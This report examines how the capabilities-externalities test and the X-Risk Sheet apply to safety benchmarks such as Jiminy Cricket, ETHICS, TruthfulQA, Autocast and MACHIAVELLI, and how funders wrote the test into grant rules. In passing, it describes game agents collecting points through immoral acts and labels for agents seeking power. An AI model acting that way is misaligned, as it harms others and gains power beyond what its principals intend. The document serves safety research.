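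The earlier posts also give cooperation between AI systems as an example of research whose result depends on the approach. Cooperation could prevent serious conflicts between the systems, but training them to do better in games where everybody can gain may mostly teach them to plan.

These verdicts differ in kind from the ones on A, B and C. A researcher can run both measurements on a method, but an area has nothing to measure yet, so the verdict is a forecast of what many people will do once they start working on the problem. That forecast depends on how somebody defines the problem for them, which in machine learning is usually with a dataset and a scoring rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that good datasets and benchmarks make research goals concrete and set off large community efforts, and the posts recommend designing metrics to steer resources towards an area. For example, one person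 could ask models to predict which of two summaries people like better, while another asks them to predict which of two actions people think is wrong. Both could call the result a test of human values, but people competing on the first would spend much of their time making models better at summarising.

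## How the test reached datasets: the X-Risk Sheet of 2022

Hendrycks and Mazeika had good reason to care which of those two tests of human values somebody publishes. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, they wrote that concrete goals and metrics drive nearly all progress in machine learning. Their only citations were a 2012 article by the computer scientist David Patterson, "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field", and a 2017 piece by David McAllester on metrics for generative models. Two citations are thin support for a claim about a whole field, but the mechanism they described is plausible. A researcher with a number to improve can try an idea, soon find out whether it worked, and drop it if it didn't. Other people then build on the ideas that worked. Without a number, people can argue for years about whether an approach has made anything better.

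Benchmarks also affect which problems researchers pick. The paper advises choosing problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and a problem looks more tractable if it has a benchmark on which researchers are making progress. So a new benchmark can attract people to a problem they would otherwise have thought too vague. But if scores on a safety benchmark rise only because models are getting more capable in general, the problem will still look tractable, and safety researchers may spend years on something that was improving without them.

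Patterson's "for better or worse" therefore matters to the argument. If a benchmark directs effort, people can ask what it directs effort towards.

### Three things the question can mean for a dataset

The two-step procedure for methods compares a system before and after a researcher applies the method. That comparison doesn't work for a dataset, because publishing one doesn't change any model's capabilities. Judging a dataset's effect would require comparing the research people do once it exists with the research they would have done without it, and nobody can run that experiment.

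Anyone who applies the test to a dataset therefore has to ask a more indirect question. Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't specify that question, and it can mean at least three things, which this report calls *material*, *effort* and *scores*.

*Material* is about whether the dataset gives developers something they can use to build more capable systems, such as training examples, software, or a simulated world where agents can practise. Suppose a group releases 200,000 careful explanations of why various plans would be dangerous, to test whether models notice hazards. A company could train a model on them, and the model would probably get better at judging plans of all kinds. The group could prevent most of this by keeping the explanations private. Judging a dataset on material means checking what the release contains and whether developers could already get something similar elsewhere.

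*Effort* is about whether people competing for a high score will work on general abilities. A secret exam of 100 questions contains almost nothing to train on, but if the questions need long chains of reasoning, entrants will work on reasoning. Of the three, this is the closest to the original worry and the hardest to check, because it requires predicting what other researchers will do.

*Scores* concerns whether results rise as models become more capable, regardless of what their developers do about safety. Researchers can check this by running many models on the benchmark, and a 2024 study did so using a statistic called the capabilities correlation.

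A dataset can do badly on one of these and well on another. If every current model scores zero on a benchmark, its scores can't follow capabilities, but the benchmark may still set off years of work on planning. A benchmark whose scores follow capabilities closely does little harm if nobody competes on it, for example because a company uses it only as a private warning gauge. Even when people do compete, a close match between scores and capabilities doesn't prove that the benchmark made anybody build a bigger model, since companies have much stronger reasons to do that. The match does suggest that the benchmark gives them little reason to do anything else.

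### Questions 9 to 14

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the X-Risk Sheet for safety papers in general, so papers on methods, theorems and datasets all get the same fifteen questions. Authors write short answers to seven of them and use checkboxes for the other eight, where a tick always marks a possible weakness. Questions 1 to 8 cover how the work might make future systems safer, questions 9 to 14 contain the capabilities-externalities test, and question 15 leaves room for clarifications.

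| Question | What the authors answer | Meaning for a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (written) | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Any of the three |
| 10 (written) | What is one way in which it hastens general capabilities or existential risks? | Any of the three |
| 11 (box) | Does it advance tasks that ordinary capabilities research already works on? | Effort |
| 12 (box) | Does it improve, or facilitate research towards, general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness? | Material and effort |
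| 13 (box) | Do general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill? | Scores |
| 14 (box) | Does it advance safety along with, or because of, advances in other capabilities? | Scores, and partly effort |

Question 12 extends the test to datasets mainly through the word "facilitate", because a set of questions can make research on reasoning easier even though it can't itself improve a model's reasoning. The sheet's long list of general goals is much the same as the one Hendrycks and Woodside gave in their posts, so authors who answer literally will have to tick this box quite often.

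Question 13 is an indirect way of asking about scores. Its reasoning is that humans are the only general intelligences anyone has data on, so if clever or highly educated people do much better at something, it probably depends on general ability. For example, education is presumably a much better predictor of how many medical facts people know than of whether they return a lost wallet. This gives authors some evidence before anyone has tested a model. But unlike people, models differ from one another in size, training data and training methods, so a skill that hardly depends on education in people could still improve steadily as developers build larger models.

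For question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested arguing that the work improves safety and then that it has no appreciable effect on capabilities. The sheet doesn't require measuring either effect, although the same paper recommends measuring both for methods. Accepting an argument alone is reasonable for a new dataset, where there may be nothing to measure yet, but it also lets researchers who propose a method skip an experiment they could have run.

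The instructions at the top warn that individual answers "do not decisively imply relevance or irrelevance to existential risk reduction". They also tell authors to leave a box empty if the question doesn't apply, so an empty box can mean either "no" or "not applicable". For example, someone who thinks question 14 is about methods could leave it empty for any dataset, on the grounds that a dataset doesn't advance capabilities or safety by itself.

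The X-Risk Sheet also has no rule for adding up the answers. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, mentions the sheet as an example of a checklist and describes it as support for individual researchers. The review notes that some checklists come with decision rules, such as consulting management if a certain condition holds. The sheet has no such rules, so a paper's authors or readers decide what to do next, whether it has four ticks or none.

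### A benchmark made from old adventure games

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five existing papers as examples. Three of the papers present methods for making models more robust or detecting faults, and one is a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power. The fifth presents a benchmark suite, so it best shows how the sheet works on a dataset.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the actions a player can take in 25 text adventures as morally good or bad. In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "open the door". The games, all by Infocom, include *Zork I* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

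The games' source code had recently resurfaced. A group of students learned the old programming language it was written in and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines, marking every morally relevant event. Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2, and lying or trespassing is a 1. When two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the seriousness 95% of the time.

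The labels showed that the games often award points for bad behaviour. In expert walkthroughs, which are recorded routes to a full score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game awards points for gruesomely killing a lizard. An AI agent trained to collect points would learn to do the same, which is the hazard the team wanted researchers to work on.

Every run produces two main scores. *Percent Completion* is the share of the remaining points that the agent collects. *Immorality* is the sum of the degrees of the agent's bad acts towards others, so an agent that commits one murder and two thefts gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The team also divided Immorality by Percent Completion to get *Relative Immorality*, the amount of immorality per percent of progress.

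The team started with CALM, the best existing agent for such games. In CALM, the language model GPT-2 suggests commands, and a second component, trained by trial and error, estimates how many points each will lead to. The team added what it called an artificial conscience. This is another language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, that rates how immoral each command is. If the rating is above a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the command's estimated value. Suppose "take the purse" has an estimated value of 4 and "knock on the door" has 1. If the conscience flags the theft, the 4 becomes −6, and the agent will almost certainly knock.

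| Player | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing with an untrained network | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| CALM with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| CALM with the annotators' own labels as its conscience | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Human expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The conscience reduced Immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its own averages.) About half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and Immorality rose in three others, so the reduction in a typical game was smaller than the average suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the conscience did better than stopping the plain agent early, which can reduce harm simply because the agent plays for less time.

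If the conscience is judged as a method, it looks like model B from the earlier example, with better safety and about the same capability. But the agents of 2021 collected less than 4% of the points in these games, too few to show whether a skilled player could behave well and still score about as high. The human walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts and still have a high Immorality score, presumably because some puzzles require the player to do something bad. An agent with a perfect conscience might never finish the games that contain such puzzles.

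### The Jiminy Cricket sheet, compared with the paper

In their answer to question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika defended the benchmark by pointing out that its games overlap with Jericho, an existing collection of text games for AI agents. They argued that it therefore added few new environments for developing agents' raw abilities and only gave existing research on text games a "safety dimension". In their answer to question 10, they admitted that the team had contributed to capabilities in one way, by modifying Hugging Face Transformers, a standard research software library, to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently so that the experiments would finish in a reasonable time.

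They left all four capability boxes, 11 to 14, empty. For question 12, they explained that the faster code was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speedups, so publishing it made little difference. The only box they ticked on the sheet was question 6, which is about whether AI systems are unlikely ever to do much better than humans at the task. Humans had labelled all the scenarios, so humans can already avoid the harmful acts.

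The defence about Jericho's material mostly holds up, because the five games added were few compared with the 50 or so that Jericho already had. But the sheet describes the new material less completely than the 2021 paper, which advertised "previously unavailable high-quality games". Five of these, including *Moonmist* and *Deadline*, had originally given players no points, so agents that learn from rewards couldn't train on them until the team wrote reward systems. The team also supplied expert walkthroughs, a more complete record of the objects in each game, and a way to start agents partway through, all of which would help somebody who only wanted an agent that plays better.

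The faster code is harder to reconcile with the unchecked box. When CALM generated several candidate commands for one scene, the original library copied the scene's description for each candidate and processed every copy separately. The team's version processed the description once. In one experiment on *Zork I*, the team's changes to the agent and the library cut the running time from 5.04 hours to 3.95 and peak memory from 9.06 gigabytes to 2.52. Question 12 lists both efficiency and generation, so the answer to the question, read literally, is yes.

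Hendrycks and Mazeika instead answered a question about what would have happened otherwise. Krueger had heard the same argument from his colleagues in 2019, that somebody else would soon do the same thing. It is stronger here because other tools had apparently done it already. This is a sensible way to judge the actual harm, but if authors may leave a box empty whenever the marginal effect is small, readers can't tell whether an empty box means that a paper had no effect on capabilities or that it had one its authors considered unimportant.

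On effort, the main problem is that text adventures already tested capabilities. Researchers ran a competition for game-playing agents from 2016 to 2018, and several groups were building better agents. With the team's modifications, CALM's score on *Zork I* rose from 28.55 to 31.31, a small advance on the kind of task that question 11 covers.

The score that later entrants compete on would determine what they work on. If they compete only on Immorality, the easiest way to win is to build an agent that stands still and harms nobody. Relative Immorality avoids this, but it rewards skill. If CALM collected twice as many points while doing the same harm, its Relative Immorality would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43, which would beat the 0.52 scored by the agent with the conscience. Showing Immorality and Percent Completion side by side largely solves both problems, because anybody can see whether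 an agent that did less harm also played better, worse or the same. This is probably the best feature of the design. Each run measures both safety and capability, which is what Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to report for their methods a year later.

There is mixed evidence on whether scores rise with general capability. CALM played much better than the untrained agent and did slightly more harm, so skill at the game clearly didn't reduce harm by itself. Skill with language might reduce it. The model behind the conscience got only 63.4% on a hard test of everyday moral questions, and replacing its ratings with the annotators' labels reduced Immorality almost to zero. The team concluded that better models of morality would improve conduct further, and noted that language models were already slowly getting better at predicting whether people would consider an act good or bad. A later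 entrant could therefore probably improve the Immorality score just by using a stronger language model, which would be a safety gain resulting from a capability gain, as in question 14. Leaving the box at question 14 empty is defensible for the experiments of 2021, but less so for other people's later work with the benchmark.

### Authors as their own judges

Hendrycks and Mazeika were joint first authors on the Jiminy Cricket paper, so in the only worked example for a benchmark, two of its makers judged their own work. They were fairly frank, voluntarily mentioning the GPT-2 code and conceding that the games offer few opportunities to seek power, so one could argue that the moral scenarios have no direct bearing on existential risk.

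Still, the pair ticked only one of the 20 capability boxes across the five sheets. That was question 13 for *Outlier Exposure*, another of their papers, which trains anomaly detectors on varied examples of unusual data. They ticked it because people differ in how well they spot anomalies, but they still concluded that the work improved the balance between safety and capabilities. They had chosen all five papers as examples of work that reduces risk, so few ticks are to be expected. A sheet for a benchmark that they thought did more for capabilities than for safety would have been more informative, but they didn't include one.

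In three of the five sheets, they described a possible route to greater capabilities under question 10 and left question 12 empty. These sheets cover Jiminy Cricket, *adversarial training* (training a model on inputs designed to fool it) and *Outlier Exposure*. Other researchers had found that a version of adversarial training improves language models, but the pair didn't count this because that version wasn't part of the paper in question. For Outlier Exposure, they acknowledged that anomaly detection could help with active learning, in which a system chooses the examples it learns from, but noted that the two fields had rarely influenced each other.

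Each of these explanations is reasonable on its own, but together they show that the answers depend on how far ahead authors look, which the sheet doesn't specify. This matters much more for a dataset than for a method, because a method has some effect as soon as its inventors run it, while nearly all of a dataset's effects come later, when other people use it. Authors who count only their own paper's effects can leave the boxes empty for almost any benchmark.

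One early critic compared the sheet to the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before running a study. As he remembered it, most students did whatever they had already planned and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. He thought researchers could describe some unlikely case in which almost any AI paper reduces existential risk, and he feared that widespread use of the sheet would push those with nothing to say about safety into claiming a benefit.

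Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that people would exploit questionnaires, but could exploit private conversations and vague blog posts far more easily. Once authors write down a specific claim, other people can attack it. The Jiminy Cricket sheet supports this reply, at least for the written answers. Anyone can compare its claim about Jericho with the paper and find the five games that agents previously couldn't train on, whereas the four empty boxes alone would have given a sceptic almost nothing to check. The same person was wary of every conference requiring the sheet, and preferred to ask for it only from papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors want AI safety money.

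## Early benchmarks judged by the test, 2020 to 2023

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper contains a filled-in sheet for only one benchmark, Jiminy Cricket, but its arguments also apply to several that are much better known. Hendrycks had helped create most of these, some before he had worked out the test. The closest published verdicts usually cover a whole research area, such as moral decision-making or forecasting, so readers have to infer what they imply for a particular benchmark.

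A benchmark can do badly on the capabilities-externalities test even when research on the same problem passes, because entrants can raise their benchmark scores just by using a stronger model.

### ETHICS and knowledge of morality

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021), which they had put online in 2020. The dataset consists of short descriptions of everyday situations, and a model has to predict the moral judgement people would make. For example, the model might have to decide whether an action is clearly wrong, or which of two experiences is more pleasant for the person who has it.

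In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues cited ETHICS for two kinds of work: building models of wellbeing that don't copy people's cognitive biases, and building models that can tell clear-cut cases from ones on which people strongly disagree. A year later, Hendrycks approved of work on moral decision-making in general, provided researchers avoided task preferences. He also warned about consequentialist theories, which judge an action by its results. Predicting results takes a good model of the world, and improving that model helps with nearly everything, so he advised researchers to use whatever predictive ability their AI systems already had. One of his examples was studying, which may make a student less happy today but happier later. He thought it would be useful for AI systems to forecast such effects better than people can, but told researchers to be wary of the externalities.

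The verdict seems right about *material*, meaning what developers could reuse from a release, since a collection of moral judgements contains little that would help a model write software or design chips. ETHICS does less well on *scores*, because moral judgement depends partly on understanding the world. Someone could therefore expect a higher score from entering a larger language model, without any new ideas about ethics.

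A high ETHICS score also shows only that a model knows what people consider wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that sociopaths can be intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to act morally. The artificial conscience in Jiminy Cricket was meant to make moral knowledge affect behavior. In that setup, better moral knowledge should reduce harm wherever it comes from. So higher ETHICS scores from bigger models have some value, but they would probably have come even if nobody had worked on ETHICS.

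### MMLU and MATH

Two other benchmarks from the same period look like plain capability benchmarks. MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2021), contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), contains 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, each with a worked solution. Hendrycks was the first author of both papers, and Mazeika co-authored the MMLU paper.

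The agendas contain no direct verdict on MMLU or MATH. The 2021 agenda mentions MMLU once, in its discussion of how systems could learn human values. Hendrycks and colleagues cited it there when arguing that models used in legal settings must understand justice, so "models should be taught the law". This gives a safety reason for MMLU's law questions, but they are a small part of the benchmark. The agenda doesn't cite MATH. It mentions that other groups were using mathematics olympiads to build expert-level mathematicians, and suggests that researchers might do something similar with the philosophy olympiad. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika cited neither MMLU nor MATH.

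MMLU and MATH would both do badly if someone filled in the X-Risk Sheet for them now. Many of MMLU's questions come from exams, which counts against it on question 13. MATH mostly requires reasoning, which is one of the general goals in question 12. MATH also does poorly on *material*, because developers can train models on its worked solutions, and this will presumably make the models better at other kinds of step-by-step argument.

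There is still a reasonable safety case for such benchmarks, because researchers applying the test need to measure general capabilities to show that a method leaves them unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested ImageNet accuracy and Atari rewards, but these are of little use for language models, for which MMLU is an obvious choice. The 2021 agenda also urged large research groups to scan their models for unnoticed abilities, though it recommended concentrating on those that could create or reduce hazards.

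This argument supports having a benchmark more than it supports publishing one. A research group could measure side effects just as well with unreleased exam questions, and nobody would then build models to do well on them. But other groups couldn't check the results, and every group would need its own exam. Exam questions and competition problems were already easy to find, so somebody else would probably have published something similar before long, which weakens the criticism of MMLU and MATH. By the logic of the test, they are poor safety benchmarks, but the capabilities progress they cause may be tolerable because they make possible the measurements that the test requires.

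### TruthfulQA and the three parts of truthfulness

Lin, Hilton and Evans published *TruthfulQA* in 2021. It has 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception or superstition, so a language model that imitates what people write will tend to get them wrong too. Hendrycks was not an author, although the 2021 agenda thanks Hilton and Evans for their comments.

Hendrycks and colleagues cited the benchmark approvingly twice in that agenda, though only as a numbered reference. They used it as evidence that language models produce more misconceptions as they get larger, and again when calling for training that discourages models from repeating misconceptions. Judged by scores alone, a benchmark on which bigger models do worse is close to ideal, because developers can't raise their scores just by building a bigger model.

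In their 2022 argument, Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss truthfulness as a goal and don't mention TruthfulQA. They say that making a model more truthful can mean improving its accuracy, calibration or honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs. A calibrated model has the right amount of confidence, so when it predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. An honest model asserts only what it believes.

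Suppose someone asks a model what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and it answers that they get arthritis, a popular belief without good evidence. At least three different faults could explain this answer. The percentages below are invented.

| Fault | What is going on in the model | Repair | Answer after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is 90% sure that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis | Teach it more medicine | Nothing much happens |
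| Calibration | It is 90% sure, but only 60% of the claims it is this sure of are true | Lower its confidence to 60% | Perhaps arthritis, but this is quite uncertain |
| Honesty | It thinks arthritis very unlikely, but repeats what people usually write | Get it to report its own belief | Nothing much happens |

Only the repair to accuracy teaches the model anything about joints, and a model that knows more medicine is more useful for many purposes unrelated to safety. The repair to calibration leaves the model's wrong guess in place but gives users a reason to check it. The repair to honesty produces a correct answer from knowledge the model already had. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommended that researchers who want a clear safety gain work on calibration and honesty, since standard accuracy "clearly advances general capabilities".

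TruthfulQA's main weakness under the test is that the final answers alone don't show whether a model has become more accurate or more honest. Its original scoring gives some credit for caution, because an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful. To stop models from scoring well by declining every question, Lin and colleagues also counted how many answers were both true and informative. In the multiple-choice version, a model has to pick one of the listed answers, so caution earns no credit and knowledge presumably matters more.

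The finding that larger models did worse does not settle this criticism, because it described the models of 2021. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) expected models to get better at questions with known answers as developers made them larger, fine-tuned them and let them look things up in reliable sources. Evans co-wrote that paper too. If they were right, TruthfulQA would go from doing very well on *scores* to doing badly, even though its questions had not changed. A 2024 study measured how closely TruthfulQA scores follow general capabilities.

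One can object that accuracy also matters for safety, because a medical assistant that is sincerely wrong may harm the people who rely on it. This is compatible with the 2022 argument, under which the rest of the field would work on accuracy.

A stronger objection is that honesty, even if it was the better goal, was much harder than truthfulness to turn into a benchmark in 2022. Anyone with a reference answer can check whether a statement is true, but checking whether it is honest requires knowing what the model believes. Hendrycks reported criticism that that year's honesty tools were very fragile, and that studies used contrived situations in which researchers goaded models into lying.

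### Autocast and the warning about forecasting

Autocast is the best case for checking whether the test influenced a dataset, because its authors included the two people who wrote the X-Risk Sheet, and both works appeared in June 2022. Zou and colleagues collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. One is how many vacancies will arise on the US Supreme Court in 2021, and others concern events decades away. Each question comes with the daily combined forecast of the tournament's participants.

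Because many of the events have already happened, a model could remember the outcome. The team therefore added more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that a model can answer each question using only news from before the event. The 2021 agenda had similarly proposed testing forecasting systems on pivotal historical events with data from before those events.

The main score combines true-or-false questions, multiple-choice questions and numerical estimates. Perfect forecasts score 100, and random guesses score 18.8. The table shows the scores of T5, a family of language models, at three sizes.

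| Forecaster | 0.2 billion parameters | 0.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 without news | 32.4 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| T5 with ten retrieved news articles | 33.5 | 37.4 | 40.6 |

The human crowd scored 82.5. On true-or-false questions alone, the largest model with news was right 65% of the time and the crowd 92%.

Without the news, larger models forecast no better than smaller ones, but with it the largest model scored seven points more than the smallest. Zou and colleagues inferred that larger models make better use of the articles they retrieve, and thought that improving this further could bring large gains. Finding and reading relevant documents is a very general ability, so the result encourages work on general capabilities.

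Hendrycks and Mazeika were unusually hesitant about machine learning for better forecasts and decisions. They called it a "tentative" area that would be less fruitful for safety if its externalities proved hard to avoid. Hendrycks, who mentioned that his group was building benchmarks for geopolitical forecasting, went further and wrote that people should discourage the work if it appeared to contribute to general capabilities.

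He hoped that it wouldn't, because much of the work would be engineering that doesn't change the underlying models, and because forecasting ability and IQ "are not strongly related" in people. The evidence on IQ is mixed. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, which Zou and colleagues list among their references, followed a forecasting tournament on world politics and found that cognitive ability was one of the main predictors of accuracy. Hendrycks also recorded the critics' reply that prediction is "the essence of intelligence". The X-Risk Sheet supports the critics' view, at least if authors answer it literally, because "general prediction" comes first in question 12's list of general goals. The same list includes models accessing the internet, which is similar to retrieving news.

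Still, Autocast contains one result of the kind that the test is meant to encourage, an improvement in a safety measure at about the same level of capability. The team built a second system, which also learned from the crowd's daily forecasts. Its largest version scored 40.1, about the same as the largest T5 with news, which scored 40.6. But its confidence was much more reliable, with a calibration error of 17%, compared with 40% for the T5 model and 8% for the crowd. The comparison is imperfect because the second system was somewhat larger and worked differently.

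The headline score doesn't reflect this improvement because it counts only accuracy. Zou and colleagues wrote that they eventually wanted models to be both accurate and well calibrated, but entrants competing on that score have no reason to care about calibration. Ranking entrants by calibration alone would not work either. The team balanced the true-or-false questions so that about half the answers are true, so a program that always answers "50%" would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. Accuracy dominates scores that combine the two, such as the Brier score that forecasters often use, and for that reason Hendrycks advised safety researchers against using the Brier score as their main measure of calibration. The obvious solution is to report accuracy and calibration side by side, much as Jiminy Cricket does with points and harm.

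The same paper shows how much the scoring rule affects what a benchmark measures. Autocast had fewer than a thousand numerical questions for training, so the paper also introduces IntervalQA, about 30,000 questions with numerical answers taken from existing datasets that include MMLU and MATH. A model has to give a range for each answer at several levels of confidence, and its 80% ranges, for example, should contain the right answer 80% of the time. This scoring turns questions written to test knowledge and reasoning into a test of calibration. Calibration still partly followed model size. The calibration error fell from 19.1 for the smallest model to 13.5 for the largest, although the two models in between were about equal.

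A later paper, *AutoCast++* (2023), used the benchmark to evaluate a forecasting system that finds and ranks relevant news articles. This is mostly research on retrieval, as one would have predicted from the original results. But the paper leaves out newer language models, because they may have learned from text written after the events in question. This precaution also keeps anyone from moving up the ranking just by using the latest model. The protection ends once someone adds new questions, which Zou and colleagues planned to do regularly.

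The safety benefit is rather speculative. The original hope was that better forecasts would help leaders avoid rash decisions in something like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Hendrycks noted the criticism that a benchmark would need decades of historical data to measure how well systems predict such rare events, and Autocast's news begins in 2016. A system could predict approval ratings and border reopenings very well and still be no help in a nuclear crisis. Under the condition Hendrycks had set, Autocast looks like a doubtful case at best, though including calibration in the headline score would have made it a better one.

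### Videos, wellbeing and MACHIAVELLI

In *How Would the Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika and colleagues released two datasets with more than 60,000 videos in total. In one, a model predicts which emotions a video will cause in viewers. In the other, it predicts which of several videos viewers will find more pleasant. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested roughly this in the 2021 agenda, where they proposed modelling what people find pleasant and how stimuli affect their emotions. They wanted recommender systems to serve people's wellbeing instead of just keeping them watching.

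The verdict on moral decision-making as an area covers this work fairly well, because wellbeing is one of the enduring values that Hendrycks recommended modelling. But judging one clip more pleasant than another is fairly close to "I like this Netflix movie", his example of a task preference with obvious externalities. The difference, which seems to me real but narrow, is that viewers rate how the video makes them feel rather than how well a system did its job, so a model gets no credit for being clever.

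The datasets are more open to criticism on *scores*. A model has to recognise what is happening in a clip of somebody falling off a ladder before it can predict how a viewer will feel about it, so models that understand video better should score higher. Mazeika and colleagues took video models that other researchers had trained to recognise actions and adapted them to predict emotions. This follows the advice to use abilities that models already have. But they also hoped that the datasets would encourage progress in understanding video, which is a general capability.

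MACHIAVELLI, which Pan, Chan and colleagues presented in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), is closer to Jiminy Cricket. It consists of 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions, so an agent doesn't need to work out which commands a game accepts. Labels record when an agent harms others, breaks ethical rules or gains power. The power labels fill a gap in Jiminy Cricket, whose games offer few opportunities to seek power, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had admitted in their sheet for it.

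The verdict on this area is also favourable, because Hendrycks expected more capable systems to have more reason to seek power. If he was right, developers can't expect models to score better for restraint just because they are more capable, and a safety benchmark should have this property.

MACHIAVELLI also measures how well agents achieve the games' goals, and Pan and colleagues found some tension between achieving those goals and behaving well. Their stated aim was agents that improve on both safety and capabilities. The benchmark could therefore share a flaw with Jiminy Cricket's Relative Immorality, because an agent that earns more points while doing the same harm would have better combined results even though it had improved only at playing the games.

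### Who gave the verdicts

Research on systems' behaviour and values received favourable verdicts, while research on their knowledge and predictive ability received doubtful ones. The benchmarks fit this division only loosely. ETHICS belongs to a favoured area but largely measures knowledge, while Autocast belongs to a doubtful one but includes a useful measure of calibration. Benchmarks that score good conduct and skill separately do best on the test, because outsiders can see which of the two improved.

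Hendrycks, writing with Mazeika or Woodside, gave all the area verdicts, and he was an author of every benchmark discussed here except TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's goal is also the one that he and Mazeika most clearly told safety researchers to narrow. He may have been harder on other people's work, but the pattern could also arise because researchers choose projects in areas they already think are good. He openly doubted forecasting even while his own group was working on it. Still, readers can't distinguish good judgement from favouritism when the same person sets the standard, builds the benchmark and decides whether it passes.

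The test doesn't seem to have stopped any of these benchmarks. All are public, and the 2022 discussions don't describe a dataset that anyone withheld or redesigned because of its externalities. This is unsurprising for ETHICS, MMLU, MATH and TruthfulQA, which were already in use when Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the test down. Autocast is more telling, because it came out with an accuracy score as its headline measure even though two of its authors had just warned about the area.

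Independent reviewers could have helped before the benchmark's release, for instance by asking why the headline score left out calibration. They can also help afterwards, because a claim about *effort* is a prediction about other researchers' work that can be checked. Anyone can read the papers that use a benchmark and count how many improved calibration, restraint or honesty, and how many mainly improved retrieval or reasoning.

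## The test in prize rules and grant calls, 2022 to 2025

Funders can ask a benchmark's makers questions like these before release and refuse funding if they dislike the answers. Some funders wrote a version of the test into their rules between 2022 and 2025. But the funder with by far the largest benchmark budget expected its grants to speed up AI somewhat, and went ahead because it thought the benefits were larger.

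### Prizes for benchmark ideas, 2022

In 2022, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation that Hendrycks had co-founded, announced *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*. It offered $50,000 to $100,000 per prize and between $100,000 and $500,000 in total, depending on the quality of the entries. Entrants could submit a short write-up without a dataset or code. The judges were Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns, one of the makers of ETHICS. The money came through the regranting programme of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

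The organisers asked for benchmarks that would "motivate or advance research that reduces existential risks from AI". The announcement had no separate rule about general capabilities, and entrants did not have to address the test to win. It referred them for ideas to Hendrycks's fifth post, where he gave verdicts on whole research areas. It also suggested forecasting as a topic, despite Hendrycks's doubts about it.

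An unfinished draft that appears to come from the competition's website went further. Its writers preferred honesty to truthfulness as a topic because honesty is "more orthogonal to general model capabilities", as Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued. They steered entrants away from task preferences for a similar reason, and wanted cybersecurity benchmarks to reward defence and be of little use to attackers. Somebody had written "Cap ex?", presumably short for capabilities externalities, beside the topic of detecting new abilities in models. The note suggests that the organisers already had doubts about benchmarks that measure capabilities, though a draft is weak evidence of what the judges would have required.

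The judges never had to settle those doubts. FTX collapsed in November 2022. An early reply to worried readers said the competition was still on, but a later comment under the Center for AI Safety's post said it had been cancelled. The commenter, who had played no part in the decision, thought the funding was gone.

### The National Science Foundation's exclusion, 2023

The clearest exclusion came from the US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a grant call posted on 27 February 2023. It offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. The call ruled out projects whose safety gains would come "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety", and gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric.

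*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the call after a year of negotiation, said the call put research with high capabilities externalities "explicitly out of scope". One reader objected that the call's wording was narrower. As the reader understood it, the wording excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent, and might still allow work that improves a model's awareness of its own situation, or tools that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

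The invented models from 2022 show that the reader was right. Model C gained eight points of safety over the starting model, all from its extra capability, so the clause excludes it. Model D gained twelve points, eight of them from capability, so the clause probably excludes it too, even though it beat the trend and met the weaker of the two standards. A fifth model that was as capable as C and D but gained twenty points of safety would qualify, because only eight of those points would come from capability. It would still have the same capabilities externality as C and D. The foundation was limiting the share of the safety gain that came from better performance, whereas the stricter 2022 standard limits the gain in performance itself.

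The call also invited some work with an obvious side effect on capabilities. According to the call, safety may need methods for inspecting a model's internal logic and for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although Hendrycks had considered adversarial robustness one of the easiest areas for improving safety without improving capabilities.

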